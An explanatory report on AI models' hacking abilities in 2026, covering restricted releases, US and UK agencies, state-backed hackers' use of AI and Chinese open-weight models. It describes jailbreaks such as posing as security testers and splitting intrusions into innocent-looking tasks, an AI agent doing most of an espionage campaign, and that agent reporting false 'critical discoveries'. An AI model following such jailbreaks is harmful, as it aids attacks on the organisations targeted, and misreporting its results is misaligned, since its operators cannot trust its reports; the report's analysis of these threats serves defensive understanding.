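# Government agencies and AI hacking capabilities: restricted models, espionage and coordination with developers

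## What can AI models do in hacking, and which agencies are involved?

In 2026 frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, became good enough at hacking that governments began to care who could use them. Hacking means getting a computer to do something its owner did not allow, and difficult hacking used to require one of a few experts. On 7 April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too risky to sell to the public, and offered it instead to selected companies and software maintainers. Since then intelligence, security and commerce agencies, above all in the United States and Britain, have tested such models, sought access to them and sometimes held up their release. They want the models for their own work, and they worry that state-backed hackers (groups that break into computers for a government or with its support)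 will get equally good tools. Much of this happens in secret. Public information comes from official documents, named officials and companies, and press reports. Reports that rely on anonymous sources deserve less weight than a signed order or a published test.

### One flaw, from discovery to repair

In an invented example, a small company makes a program that hospitals use to receive scanned letters. Its programmer reserved memory for a 64-character file name but forgot to check the length of incoming names. If somebody sends a 300-character name, the extra 236 characters overwrite neighbouring memory. This mistake is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone do what the software should prevent. It is also a zero-day while the company doesn't know about it or has had no time to fix it.

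A long file name sent by accident would probably just crash the program. An attacker who wants patient records has to work out what is stored in the neighbouring memory, then write a file name whose extra characters land in the right place to make the computer run the attacker's commands. A file name like this is called an exploit. Writing one can be much harder than finding the missing check, because modern computers have defences against this technique, and an attacker may have to combine several flaws to get past them.

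The company's repair, or patch, is one line of code that rejects long names. But a patch protects only the hospitals that install it, and a hospital can't always shut down its systems right away to do so. Attackers can also compare the old version with the new one to find the flaw. A hospital that hasn't updated may therefore be in more danger for a while than it was before the patch was released.

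Now suppose the attacker asks a commercial AI model to do the work. The developer has trained the model to refuse, so the attacker poses as the hospital's security team or splits the job into innocent-looking pieces. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Developers use several defences because any one of them can fail. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that OpenAI trains its model to refuse, checks the output as the model produces it, pauses suspicious answers so that a larger model can review the conversation, and looks for patterns across an account. OpenAI also used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a specialised AI chip to search automatically for jailbreaks that work across many kinds of request.

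None of that helps if the attacker has the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. They can then run the model on private machines, where the developer can't monitor conversations or close the account. They can also train it to stop refusing requests.

### Skill, speed and cost

A defender looking for a missing length check does the same work as an attacker. Writing an exploit, for example, is a good way for the defender to prove that the flaw matters. The defender then emails the company, while the attacker might break into a hospital, but a model often can't distinguish the two from the request. OpenAI conceded that its safeguards may sometimes block legitimate work for this reason.

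Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the programme that gave partners access to Mythos Preview, describes real flaws the model found. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, where automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without detecting it. In the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, the model chained several flaws to get from an ordinary user's account to complete control of the machine. Anthropic told the maintainers, who patched all of these flaws, but someone else with the same findings could have kept them secret and used them.

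The speed of AI models is a concern as well as their skill. Historically, attackers have exploited only 5 to 6 percent of discovered vulnerabilities, according to Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, and developing an attack takes experts a lot of time. This shortage of expert labour has in effect protected defenders. If a model can write an exploit within minutes or hours of finding a flaw, slow patching becomes far more dangerous. Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's state cybersecurity centre, warns public bodies that they may now have less time to patch, which many do slowly because downtime hurts the people they serve. AI can also speed up the writing of patches, but people still have to install them.

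Lower costs make more targets worth attacking. Anthropic charged its partners $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview (a token is a fragment of text, often a short word). Less than three months later, OpenAI priced GPT‑5.6 Sol at $30 per million and reported that it was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing, while using about a third of the output tokens. Together, the lower price and token use would cut the output cost of similar work to roughly a twelfth. OpenAI ran the comparison itself, and "competitive" is imprecise, so this estimate is better evidence that the cost fell than of how much it fell. Still, a drop of anything like that size would make some attacks that were previously worth trying only on targets like banks worth trying on schools too.

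### The models

The models that matter most in this history came out within eight months of each other:

- **Claude Mythos Preview** (Anthropic, 7 April 2026). A restricted release, meaning that only selected organisations could use it.
- **Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5** (Anthropic, 9 June 2026). Fable 5 was for general use, with safeguards against hacking and biological misuse, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Mythos 5 went to organisations that already had Mythos Preview, with some safeguards lifted.
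- **GPT‑5.6** (OpenAI, 26 June 2026). A family of three models, of which Sol is the strongest. It began as a limited preview for a small group of partners, at the US government's request. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an exploit but did not produce a complete working attack on its own.
- **GPT‑6 Astra** (OpenAI, 3 September 2026). The first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level for hacking. As OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) defines the level, a model that has suitable tools and access can discover zero-days in many well-defended systems and invent exploits for them, with no human directing it from step to step.
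- **GPT‑6.2 Astra** (OpenAI, 17 November 2026). The successor to GPT‑6 Astra. Ordinary paying subscribers could use it from the first day, as Rojas reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (2026).

### How big a jump was Mythos Preview?

Sceptics pointed out that Anthropic had an interest in making its own model sound formidable. In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It assessed the model's ability to find flaws separately from its ability to exploit them, and reached a different conclusion on each.

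Mythos Preview was a real jump in the ability to exploit vulnerabilities. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking tests, most of which measure exploit writing, into a single index and estimated the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, on which a model this capable would have arrived around November. The 90 percent confidence interval runs from three to thirteen months. At the low end, Mythos Preview would be no further ahead of the trend than Epoch AI's central estimate for GPT‑5.5, an OpenAI model that some people had called its equal.

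Those people had two reasons. Some of the early tests used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT‑5.5. Several older tests had also become too easy, and a test can't show which of two models is better when both score near the maximum. Newer tests, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, could still show a difference. ExploitBench consists of 41 real flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and models score points for each of sixteen steps towards running their own code there. ExploitGym has 898 real flaws, some in the Linux kernel.

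Exploit writing had also alarmed Anthropic's own researchers. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they were most concerned about the model's ability to turn flaws into building blocks and combine those into complete attacks.

The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of newly recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May, but Anthropic had just committed up to $100 million in free usage to the search. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending, and Epoch AI knew of no test of pure flaw-finding that was still hard enough to settle the question. The partner companies gave favourable testimonials, but they had received the free credits. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated the model as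 equal to elite security researchers but added that it had not found any entirely new class of flaw.

The best counter-evidence comes from curl, a code library for transferring data that experts and other AI tools had already searched for flaws. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that the model did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI took this as evidence that AI was already very good at finding flaws. That is a fair reading of the curl result, but curl is among the most heavily audited code in the world, so we can't learn much from it about the neglected hospital program with the missing length check.

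Epoch AI guesses that the practical gain in finding flaws came mostly from fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious. The maintainers of curl remarked on how few false alarms there were, even though four out of five reports on curl were wrong, and Cloudflare, another tester, agreed. A model that can write a working exploit can use it to check that a flaw it has found is real. Fewer false alarms mean less work for the people who read the reports, whose time is limited.

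By the end of the year, newer models had made much of this argument outdated. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both Astra models, with safeguards off, had broken into its hardest simulated network in every completed run. GPT‑6.2 Astra took about five hours, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organisations to reassess their resilience.

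### The agencies and their powers

Many agencies are involved, but few can give developers orders. In the United States, most of the new roles come from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order provides for a voluntary review of models before release. Its text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), includes a clause stating that it creates no authority for a mandatory licence or permit.

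| Agency | What it is for | What power it has over developers |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Gathers foreign signals intelligence and protects national security systems | Its director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", those whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold. The order gives it no veto over a release |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Helps defend civilian agencies and critical infrastructure | Its binding directives apply to civilian federal agencies, not to developers. It helps design the voluntary review |
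| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Tests AI models for the Commerce Department, as part of the standards institute NIST | Tests models by agreement with their developers |
| Bureau of Industry and Security | Runs export controls for the Commerce Department | Can require a licence before a company sends controlled technology abroad or releases it to a foreign national inside the United States |
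| National Cyber Director | Coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House | Advises on the threshold and the voluntary review, with no direct power over developers |
| Treasury | Runs federal finances. Under the order it also leads a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for flaws and the distribution of patches | Developers join the clearinghouse voluntarily |
| Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) | Investigates computer crime and foreign spying inside the United States | Can obtain a developer's records with a warrant or subpoena, but has no say over releases |
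| UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | Tests frontier models for the British government and publishes many of the results | Depends on developers for access to unreleased models |
| National Cyber Security Centre (UK) | Advises British organisations on defence, as part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ | Gives advice, which developers are free to ignore |

The Bureau of Industry and Security has the most forceful tool in the table, under a law that predates concern about AI models that hack. The other agencies rely mostly on cooperation, which developers have often had reasons to offer. Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to major new models before and after their release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Nextgov's *Anthropic’s Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (2026)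 reports that an Anthropic official said the company had briefed CISA and CAISI, among others, on Mythos Preview's offensive and defensive abilities before giving any outsider the model. But by early July the administration had also required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The NSA both breaks into foreign systems and protects American ones, and these jobs can conflict. Suppose its analysts discover the missing length check in the hospital program, and a foreign ministry runs the same software. If the NSA tells the maker, both the American hospitals and the ministry get a patch. Otherwise, the NSA's hackers can keep using the flaw, but so can anyone else who finds it. American agencies already stockpile exploits for later use, Nextgov noted. Morgan Adamski, a former executive director of US Cyber Command,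 the military's hacking force, expected Mythos Preview to prompt "a real equity conversation", by which she meant that the United States must also be able to defend at home against whatever it exploits in an adversary's network.

A model that finds thousands of flaws forces agencies to make that choice far more often. It probably also makes keeping a flaw secret riskier, since a rival with a similar model could soon find the same one. The agencies' aims are harder to establish. One person familiar with their thinking, who spoke anonymously, told Nextgov that they wanted secure code and also wanted to use AI to find weaknesses in networks. Under the June order, the NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, when a model's hacking ability is great enough to need special handling. The NSA has its own uses for that ability, and because the test is classified, outsiders can't check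 where it draws the line.

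## How have state-backed hackers used AI models?

The most detailed public account of state-backed hackers using an AI model is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). According to the paper, a Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, used Claude Code, the company's tool for programmers, to try to break into about 30 organisations. Anthropic noticed the suspicious activity in mid-September 2025, months before Claude Mythos Preview. Since then Google has reported many cases in which groups tied to China, North Korea and Russia used AI, often for smaller jobs. The FBI has blamed North Korea for stealing about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026, though people disagree about how much AI contributed.

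### The GTG-1002 campaign

Human operators chose the targets, which included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. They also built a program that split each break-in into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own, and gave these to Claude. Claude was trained to refuse such work, so the operators claimed to work for security firms that were testing defences. This jailbreak worked until Anthropic detected the sustained activity. Over the next ten days, Anthropic investigated, banned accounts and notified victims.

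Claude worked as an agent, using software tools and choosing many of its own next steps. It mapped networks, looked for vulnerabilities, wrote exploits, tested stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. In one of the report's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes deciding what to take. In a shorter post with the same title, Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign, such as whether to move from scouting a network to attacking it.

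Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work. It based this on the speed, volume and pattern of the activity, but didn't explain what counts as a unit of work. In each of the two examples, people supplied at most a seventh of the working time, which roughly fits the estimate, though the examples leave out the time people spent building the program. The percentage is also a poor measure of importance, since an operator who takes five minutes to choose a ministry as the target shapes the operation more than the model does in an hour of trying passwords.

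Claude's reports to the operators were often wrong. Some of the passwords it listed as stolen didn't work, and some of its "critical discoveries" were public information. The operators had to check its results carefully, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins and found evidence that the group had passed its access on to other teams, who could continue the spying.

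### How sure is the link to China?

Attribution means establishing who was behind an attack. Investigators compare the servers, tools, working hours and targets of one operation with those of earlier ones. An AI developer may have extra clues, such as payment details and everything the operators typed into its model. Hackers rent servers abroad and copy each other's tools, so any single clue can mislead. Investigators therefore look for several that point to the same group.

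Anthropic made its attribution with "high confidence". US intelligence agencies use this phrase for judgements that rest on good information and sound reasoning but can still be wrong. It doesn't stand for a particular probability. Anthropic did not define the phrase or publish the evidence for its attribution. Its report does say that the group had ample resources, coordinated its work professionally and went after targets of intelligence value. These details suggest a state, but they would fit Russia about as well as China.

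Anthropic's report doesn't cite any government that agreed with its attribution. Anthropic wrote that it had notified the relevant authorities but didn't name them. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, attributes the campaign to a "likely China nexus" group in its public catalogue of hacking operations. This wording is more cautious than Anthropic's, and the entry isn't independent confirmation because its details come from Anthropic.

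### Objections to Anthropic's account

Security researchers complained that the report contained no technical indicators, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers or the digital fingerprints of malicious files. Without these to search for in their own records, other companies could not check whether GTG-1002 had been on their networks, and outsiders could not verify Anthropic's account.

Anthropic did share information privately with affected organisations, and it notified authorities and industry partners. File fingerprints would also have been of limited use, since the hackers relied mainly on standard tools that legitimate testers use too. But the critics still seem to be right on this point, because server addresses would have helped and a ten-day investigation presumably turned some up.

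A handful of successes out of 30 targets is hard to interpret, because nobody knows how many of the same targets a human team would have breached or how long that would have taken. Anthropic says the successes included major technology companies and government agencies, and for an intelligence service one good source can make up for many failures.

Another objection is that GTG-1002 did nothing new, because programs that scan networks and crack passwords have existed for decades. Anthropic agrees that the tools were ordinary but finds this more worrying, because less skilled groups may also be able to get this far without developing their own malicious software. The model replaced the trained person who reads one tool's output and decides which tool to use next.

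This is a better argument than the one Anthropic stressed, that no human could have sent requests so fast, because an ordinary scanning program is also faster than any human. Anthropic's web post first gave the rate as thousands of requests per second, but a day later the company corrected this to a much lower rate: thousands of requests, often several per second.

Anthropic also had a commercial interest, since it sells AI and the report urges security teams to try AI for defence. But the report dwells on how hackers got past the company's safeguards and how often its model made things up, which an advertisement would be unlikely to do.

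### Help with routine tasks

Much of the later evidence comes from the Google team that tracks hackers, which published at least five reports on hackers' use of AI between November 2025 and November 2026. The team can see how people misuse Google's own model, Gemini, and it learns about other attacks from colleagues who investigate break-ins at client companies. It sees much less of what hackers do with other developers' models, and it may see nothing when a group runs an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) on its own machines.

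Hackers mostly use language models as other people do, to look things up and fix technical problems, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026). Some asked how finance, security and personnel departments at large companies are organized, which helps them write a convincing fraudulent email to the right employee. One tried to identify the exact computer a target owned and asked for photographs of the person using it.

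APT27, a group linked to China, used Gemini to speed up work on a program for managing a fleet of devices. Google inferred the program's purpose from its code, which supported routers and mobile hotspots and had a setting for passing traffic through three devices in a row. Commercial privacy services normally use one. A chain of such devices can make an attack appear to come from somebody's home.

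Hackers linked to Russia used AI to disguise malicious software that they sent to Ukrainian organisations. They padded two programs with harmless code to make the harmful parts harder to spot. One program checked 32 times whether the computer was on daylight saving time. In the other, the AI model had left comments identifying blocks of code that did nothing, so Google concluded that the hackers had probably asked for filler.

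According to the May report, people working for Iran, Russia, China and Saudi Arabia used AI to make propaganda such as political satire, but Google saw no breakthrough in any of it. In late 2025, Google had already listed Iran, North Korea and China among the states whose hackers were trying to use AI at many stages of an attack, from scouting a target to stealing its data.

In February 2026 Google described state-backed groups that used AI to research their targets faster and to build trust with victims before sending malicious links. These uses save time more than they add skill, so a government that already employs good hackers gains some productivity, much as a software company does.

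Banning accounts only partly prevents hackers from using AI models. Google found that hackers get anonymous access to paid models through middlemen and through systems that automatically register one account after another. Criminals also sell services such as Xanthorox, which passes requests to jailbroken commercial models, although they advertise it as an independent model.

### Automation of whole operations

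In February Google wrote that hackers were only beginning to show interest in building agents. By May it had seen a suspected Chinese group use agents against a Japanese technology firm and a prominent East Asian cybersecurity platform. One agent kept a running record of the target's systems and consulted it when choosing the next tool. Other agents looked for vulnerabilities and checked whether they were real. Google described only the early stages of an attack and gave no count of successful break-ins. Still, Google analysed this case itself, and the method closely resembles GTG-1002's, which makes Anthropic's account somewhat more believable. However, Google has a financial interest in Anthropic, having invested billions of dollars in it.

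Many of the hackers in Google's September report who had moved from chatbots to agents had direct ties to rivals of the United States, Gizmodo noted. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes one operation in which attackers used agents to break into a cloud computing service, then to plan, build and run a campaign of mass password theft, all in less than six hours. The headline quotes John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's team, who was stating an assumption, though a reasonable one by then.

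Automation also makes it harder to attribute attacks. Townsend (2026) reported in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using AI to automate and enlarge their attacks. Investigators have often taken a large, well-organised operation as a sign that a government was paying for it. That sign is much less reliable if a small gang can run thirty break-ins at once.

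In its November report, Google announced that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived". *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) summarises the cases behind this claim. In one, researchers found a system called exploit_agent on an unprotected server. It examined a software update, worked out which flaw it repaired, and wrote an exploit for computers that had not yet installed the update. It could then try the exploit without a person directing each step.

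The server also held data stolen from victims, and its operator seemed especially interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Another system, CAIRN, turned up in intrusions against organisations including American aerospace companies. Hackers used a third to scan organisations across Asia for weaknesses.

Matthews calls the users of these systems criminals and links none of the three to a government. Spies often target aerospace companies, but the choice of target isn't enough to show that a hacker is a spy. The term "autonomous" also needs qualifying. Google's publicity described hackers' systems that build attacks from software updates without human involvement. But Mancini (2026), in *Google: 'The era of autonomous attacks has arrived'*, reported that the analysts put the overall threat at "Stage 5", in which AI models carry out several stages of an attack and at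 least one human operator is still involved. By this measure, GTG-1002 had reached that stage a year earlier.

### Attacks that were impossible before

An attack would belong in this category if a skilled team couldn't have carried it out without AI, even with plenty of time. The closest candidates either don't meet that standard or have no public link to a state.

In May, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed hackers had developed with AI. The hackers were criminals who planned to use it against many victims at once. The exploit let someone who already had a password get past the second login check in a popular tool for administering computers. Google was highly confident that a model had helped, because the code read like a textbook, with long explanatory notes and an invented severity score. Google told the tool's maker, and may have prevented the attack.

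The flaw was a mistake in reasoning, since the programmer had written in an exception that trusted something it shouldn't have. Conventional bug-finding tools look for crashes and tend to miss such mistakes. Language models are good at finding them, though a careful human reader can too.

Some malicious software now queries an AI model while it is running. Google described the first examples in November 2025. PROMPTSPY, a later program for Android phones, sends a description of the victim's screen to a Gemini model and taps where the model's response indicates. Older malicious software generally needed a fixed script or a person at the controls. The method is new, but a person with remote control of the phone could do the same tapping. Google's account of PROMPTSPY does not name a state behind it. The program is also vulnerable because it depends on a service whose owner can cut it off, and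 Google disabled the accounts and other assets it found.

Google saw several groups tied to China and North Korea take a strong interest in using AI to find vulnerabilities. One group told Gemini to act as a security expert and examine router software. Hackers also experimented with a Claude add-on containing more than 85,000 past cases from a Chinese platform for reporting flaws, to help the model recognise similar mistakes in new code.

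APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and test exploits for them. Google judged that a collection of exploits this large would be impractical to manage without AI, although a government could in principle have done it by hiring more people.

The state-backed cases that Google and Anthropic have described involve familiar attacks, carried out faster or by fewer people. Similarly, Hultquist said in November that attackers were mostly still exploiting known, unrepaired flaws. These cases may understate what state-backed hackers are doing, because companies can only report the operations they detect, and the best hackers are presumably the hardest to detect. The public cases also lag behind the technology. The OpenAI models that broke into the UK AISI's hardest simulated network came out in September and November 2026, so hackers have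 had little time to use them, and investigators have had even less time to catch anyone doing so.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 hackers began stealing cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest exchange, and took about $6.3 billion. Two days later the FBI stated that North Korea "was responsible", Radcliffe reported in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*. North Korea rejected the claim.

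This attribution has more public backing than Anthropic's. The FBI and the US Secret Service both endorsed it, and the FBI published a list of the cryptocurrency addresses that held the stolen money. Cryptocurrency transactions are public, so anyone can trace the money from those addresses, as the analysis firms Elliptic and Chainalysis did. The addresses show where the money went but don't by themselves prove who took it.

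The FBI blames the North Korean group TraderTraitor for a theft from Binance, and has previously blamed it for stealing $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025 and nearly $300 million from KelpDAO in April 2026 (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). Chainalysis attributes almost 90 percent of the money lost to cryptocurrency hacks in 2026 to North Korea. Cynthia Kaiser, a former deputy director at the FBI, said the country spends such money on its weapons programme.

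AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026; the figure is in Singapore dollars) reports Binance's own account. In June, a member of the team that develops the exchange's wallets, the systems that hold cryptocurrency, downloaded a tool that hackers had tampered with. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the hackers had already learned who worked on the team. In September, a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, had an online interview with the supposed head of an invented company and downloaded malicious code.

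On 20 October the hackers used a compromised computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' machines. Nine days later they used one of those machines to start the theft. They took more than 233 million units of the currency XRP in four minutes, and the last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first. About $2.85 billion of the stolen money is now frozen.

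Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, blamed AI for the theft, telling Yahoo Finance that "AI is just making hacking so much easier now" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack*, 2026). That may be true in general, but Zhao offered no evidence there about this theft, and it is easier for an exchange's founder to blame AI than the exchange's security. In *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, Roberts (2026) expected AI to turbocharge later thefts of this kind soon.

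Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, took nearly the opposite view in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, arguing that the only novelty was that the victim had AI for the hackers to use. Segal considered the other steps old tricks, such as a fake recruiter, a malicious file and reused passwords. "None of it required a model," Segal said. Cybore sells a system that looks for suspicious activity in video calls, so Segal has a reason to emphasize fake interviews. But TraderTraitor's history supports the argument. The Record had reported on the group's fake recruiters long before this theft, along with an estimate that North Korean hackers stole $1.34 billion in 47 incidents in 2024.

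Tom Robinson, co-founder of Elliptic, thought the stolen money was more likely laundered by ordinary automation under human supervision than by an AI agent, although the laundering had at first looked like better evidence of AI use. Elliptic counted about 40,000 transactions through some 12,000 wallets, with a new wallet every 25 seconds. The people supervising the laundering may not have been North Korean. Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security firm DTEX, said that TraderTraitor quickly hands stolen funds to Chinese money launderers, who then bear the risk of losing them.

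Neither AsiaOne's summary of Binance's findings nor Segal's interview explains what Binance's internal tool was for or what the hackers got it to do. It may have saved them weeks of work or a few minutes. Restricting the sale of frontier models wouldn't have kept this tool from the hackers, because Binance was already running it.

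## How could a rival state get comparable hacking tools?

The hackers who robbed Binance used the company's own AI tool. A government that wants to use a model like Claude Mythos Preview regularly needs a more dependable source. Its companies can build their own model or train one on the answers of an American model, a shortcut known as distillation. Its spies can try to steal a restricted model's weights or a login to it.

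Chinese companies now make models nearly as capable as American ones. In December 2026, UK AISI reported that a Chinese model that anyone can download did about as well in simulated break-ins as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had given only to selected organisations in June. It is unclear how much of this progress came from distillation. No foreign state is publicly known to have stolen the weights of a leading American model.

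### Building a model

Training a frontier model takes good engineers, a lot of data and an enormous number of specialised chips. China has the engineers, but since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to Chinese buyers. About 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. These figures are based on where the chips are located, so China's share excludes any computers that Chinese companies rent abroad. Even so, a Chinese developer can probably run far fewer training experiments than an American one.

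Evaluators usually express the resulting gap in months. They find the American model that scored about the same as a new Chinese model and count the months between the two releases. The figure depends heavily on which tests they use.

In May, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was about eight months behind. CAISI used a method from school testing that estimates both students' ability and questions' difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Each model gets an ability score θ, each task gets a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). A given advantage in ability therefore multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task, and on CAISI's scale a 400-point advantage multiplies them by ten. OpenAI's GPT‑5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT‑5.5 should succeed about 93 percent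 of the time on a task where DeepSeek V4 Pro succeeds half the time.

Those scores combine hacking with mathematics, science, software engineering and abstract reasoning. On the one hacking test, a set of 285 difficult puzzles, GPT‑5.5 solved 71 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro an estimated 32 percent. DeepSeek's own selection of tests made V4 Pro look only about two months behind. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, and kept some of them private so that developers couldn't train for them. That makes its estimate more believable than DeepSeek's, although CAISI is part of a government that competes with China.

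UK AISI measures hacking alone, and it compares open-weight models with closed ones, whose weights the developer keeps private. The leading open-weight models in these tests were all Chinese, so in practice this also compares China with the United States. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The best open-weight model at the time was GLM‑5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. It matched American models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks, but in a simulated company network it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. A network attack requires carrying a plan through dozens of steps, and GLM‑5.2 tended to stall partway.

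CAISI (2026) also found GLM‑5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, but judged its overall ability closer to that of GPT‑5.2, from December 2025. By this measure, Z.ai was about two months closer to American developers in hacking than in overall ability, which is evidence against the idea that hacking would be the last skill to spread.

The next Chinese model, Kimi K3 from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, came out in July and was much more uneven. The British and American institutes tested it together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5, but Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Its exploits were far weaker. On ExploitBench,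 the best American models ran their own code in Chrome for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 for none.

Within weeks another Chinese model had improved on this. Z.ai announced GLM‑5.3 in August, and by late September researchers at Anthropic had concluded that it could build complete exploits without human help (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). In tests by the security firm Irregular, it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). Irregular had not recorded a better result from any openly available model.

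On Epoch AI's hacking index, GLM‑5.3 scored 160, between GPT‑5.4 from March (157) and GPT‑5.5 from April (162). Mythos Preview scored 165. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the lag at six to seven months and warned that some scores come from only a few tests. They seem to have counted back from October, when they were writing. Counting from GLM‑5.3's announcement in August, which is closer to UK AISI's method, gives a lag of four to five months from the same scores. Estimates of the lag can therefore differ by a couple of months just because they count from different dates.

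The latest measurement, from 8 December, is in UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which compares Moonshot's model with Anthropic's restricted model from June. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November, so the lag was about four months to release, or five to the publication of the weights. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the full attack on a small simulated company network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two of ten, which is a tie given so few attempts. On a harder version, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close.

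Neither model could break into Zero Energy, UK AISI's hardest network, though both of OpenAI's Astra models had. UK AISI judged that the gap between Chinese developers' models and the leading ones had "broadly held" as both improved. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to reach the level of today's best closed models in 2027.

These figures all compare public releases. American developers use their models internally before announcing them, so their real lead may be longer, but a Chinese laboratory working for an intelligence service wouldn't have to announce anything. The simulated networks also have no defenders trying to remove the attacker, so success there doesn't show that a model could break into a well-guarded ministry.

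### Why open weights defeat access limits

Only a few countries can build a frontier model, but others, such as North Korea or Iran, can download one if its developer publishes the weights. The copies then run on other people's machines, so the developer permanently loses the ability to close accounts, watch for misuse, improve a failed safeguard or withdraw the model, as UK AISI pointed out in July.

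Hackers can train a downloaded model to stop refusing requests, but they may not need to with the current Chinese models. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of UK AISI's hacking tasks. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM‑5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude. Anthropic sells a closed competitor to GLM‑5.3 and has an interest in that comparison. But UK AISI and CAISI also found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks they set.

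Running the models costs little. Each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost UK AISI about $42. In its July tests, a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM‑5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at advertised prices. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but at that price a hacker can afford many more attempts.

Epoch AI tested GLM‑5.3 on Firefox under controlled conditions. Firefox's developers work in public, so a fix is visible in the code before the updated browser reaches users. Bogaart and colleagues reported that GLM‑5.3 worked backwards from such fixes to build working exploits for six versions of Firefox at about $1,000 each, which a state-backed group could easily afford.

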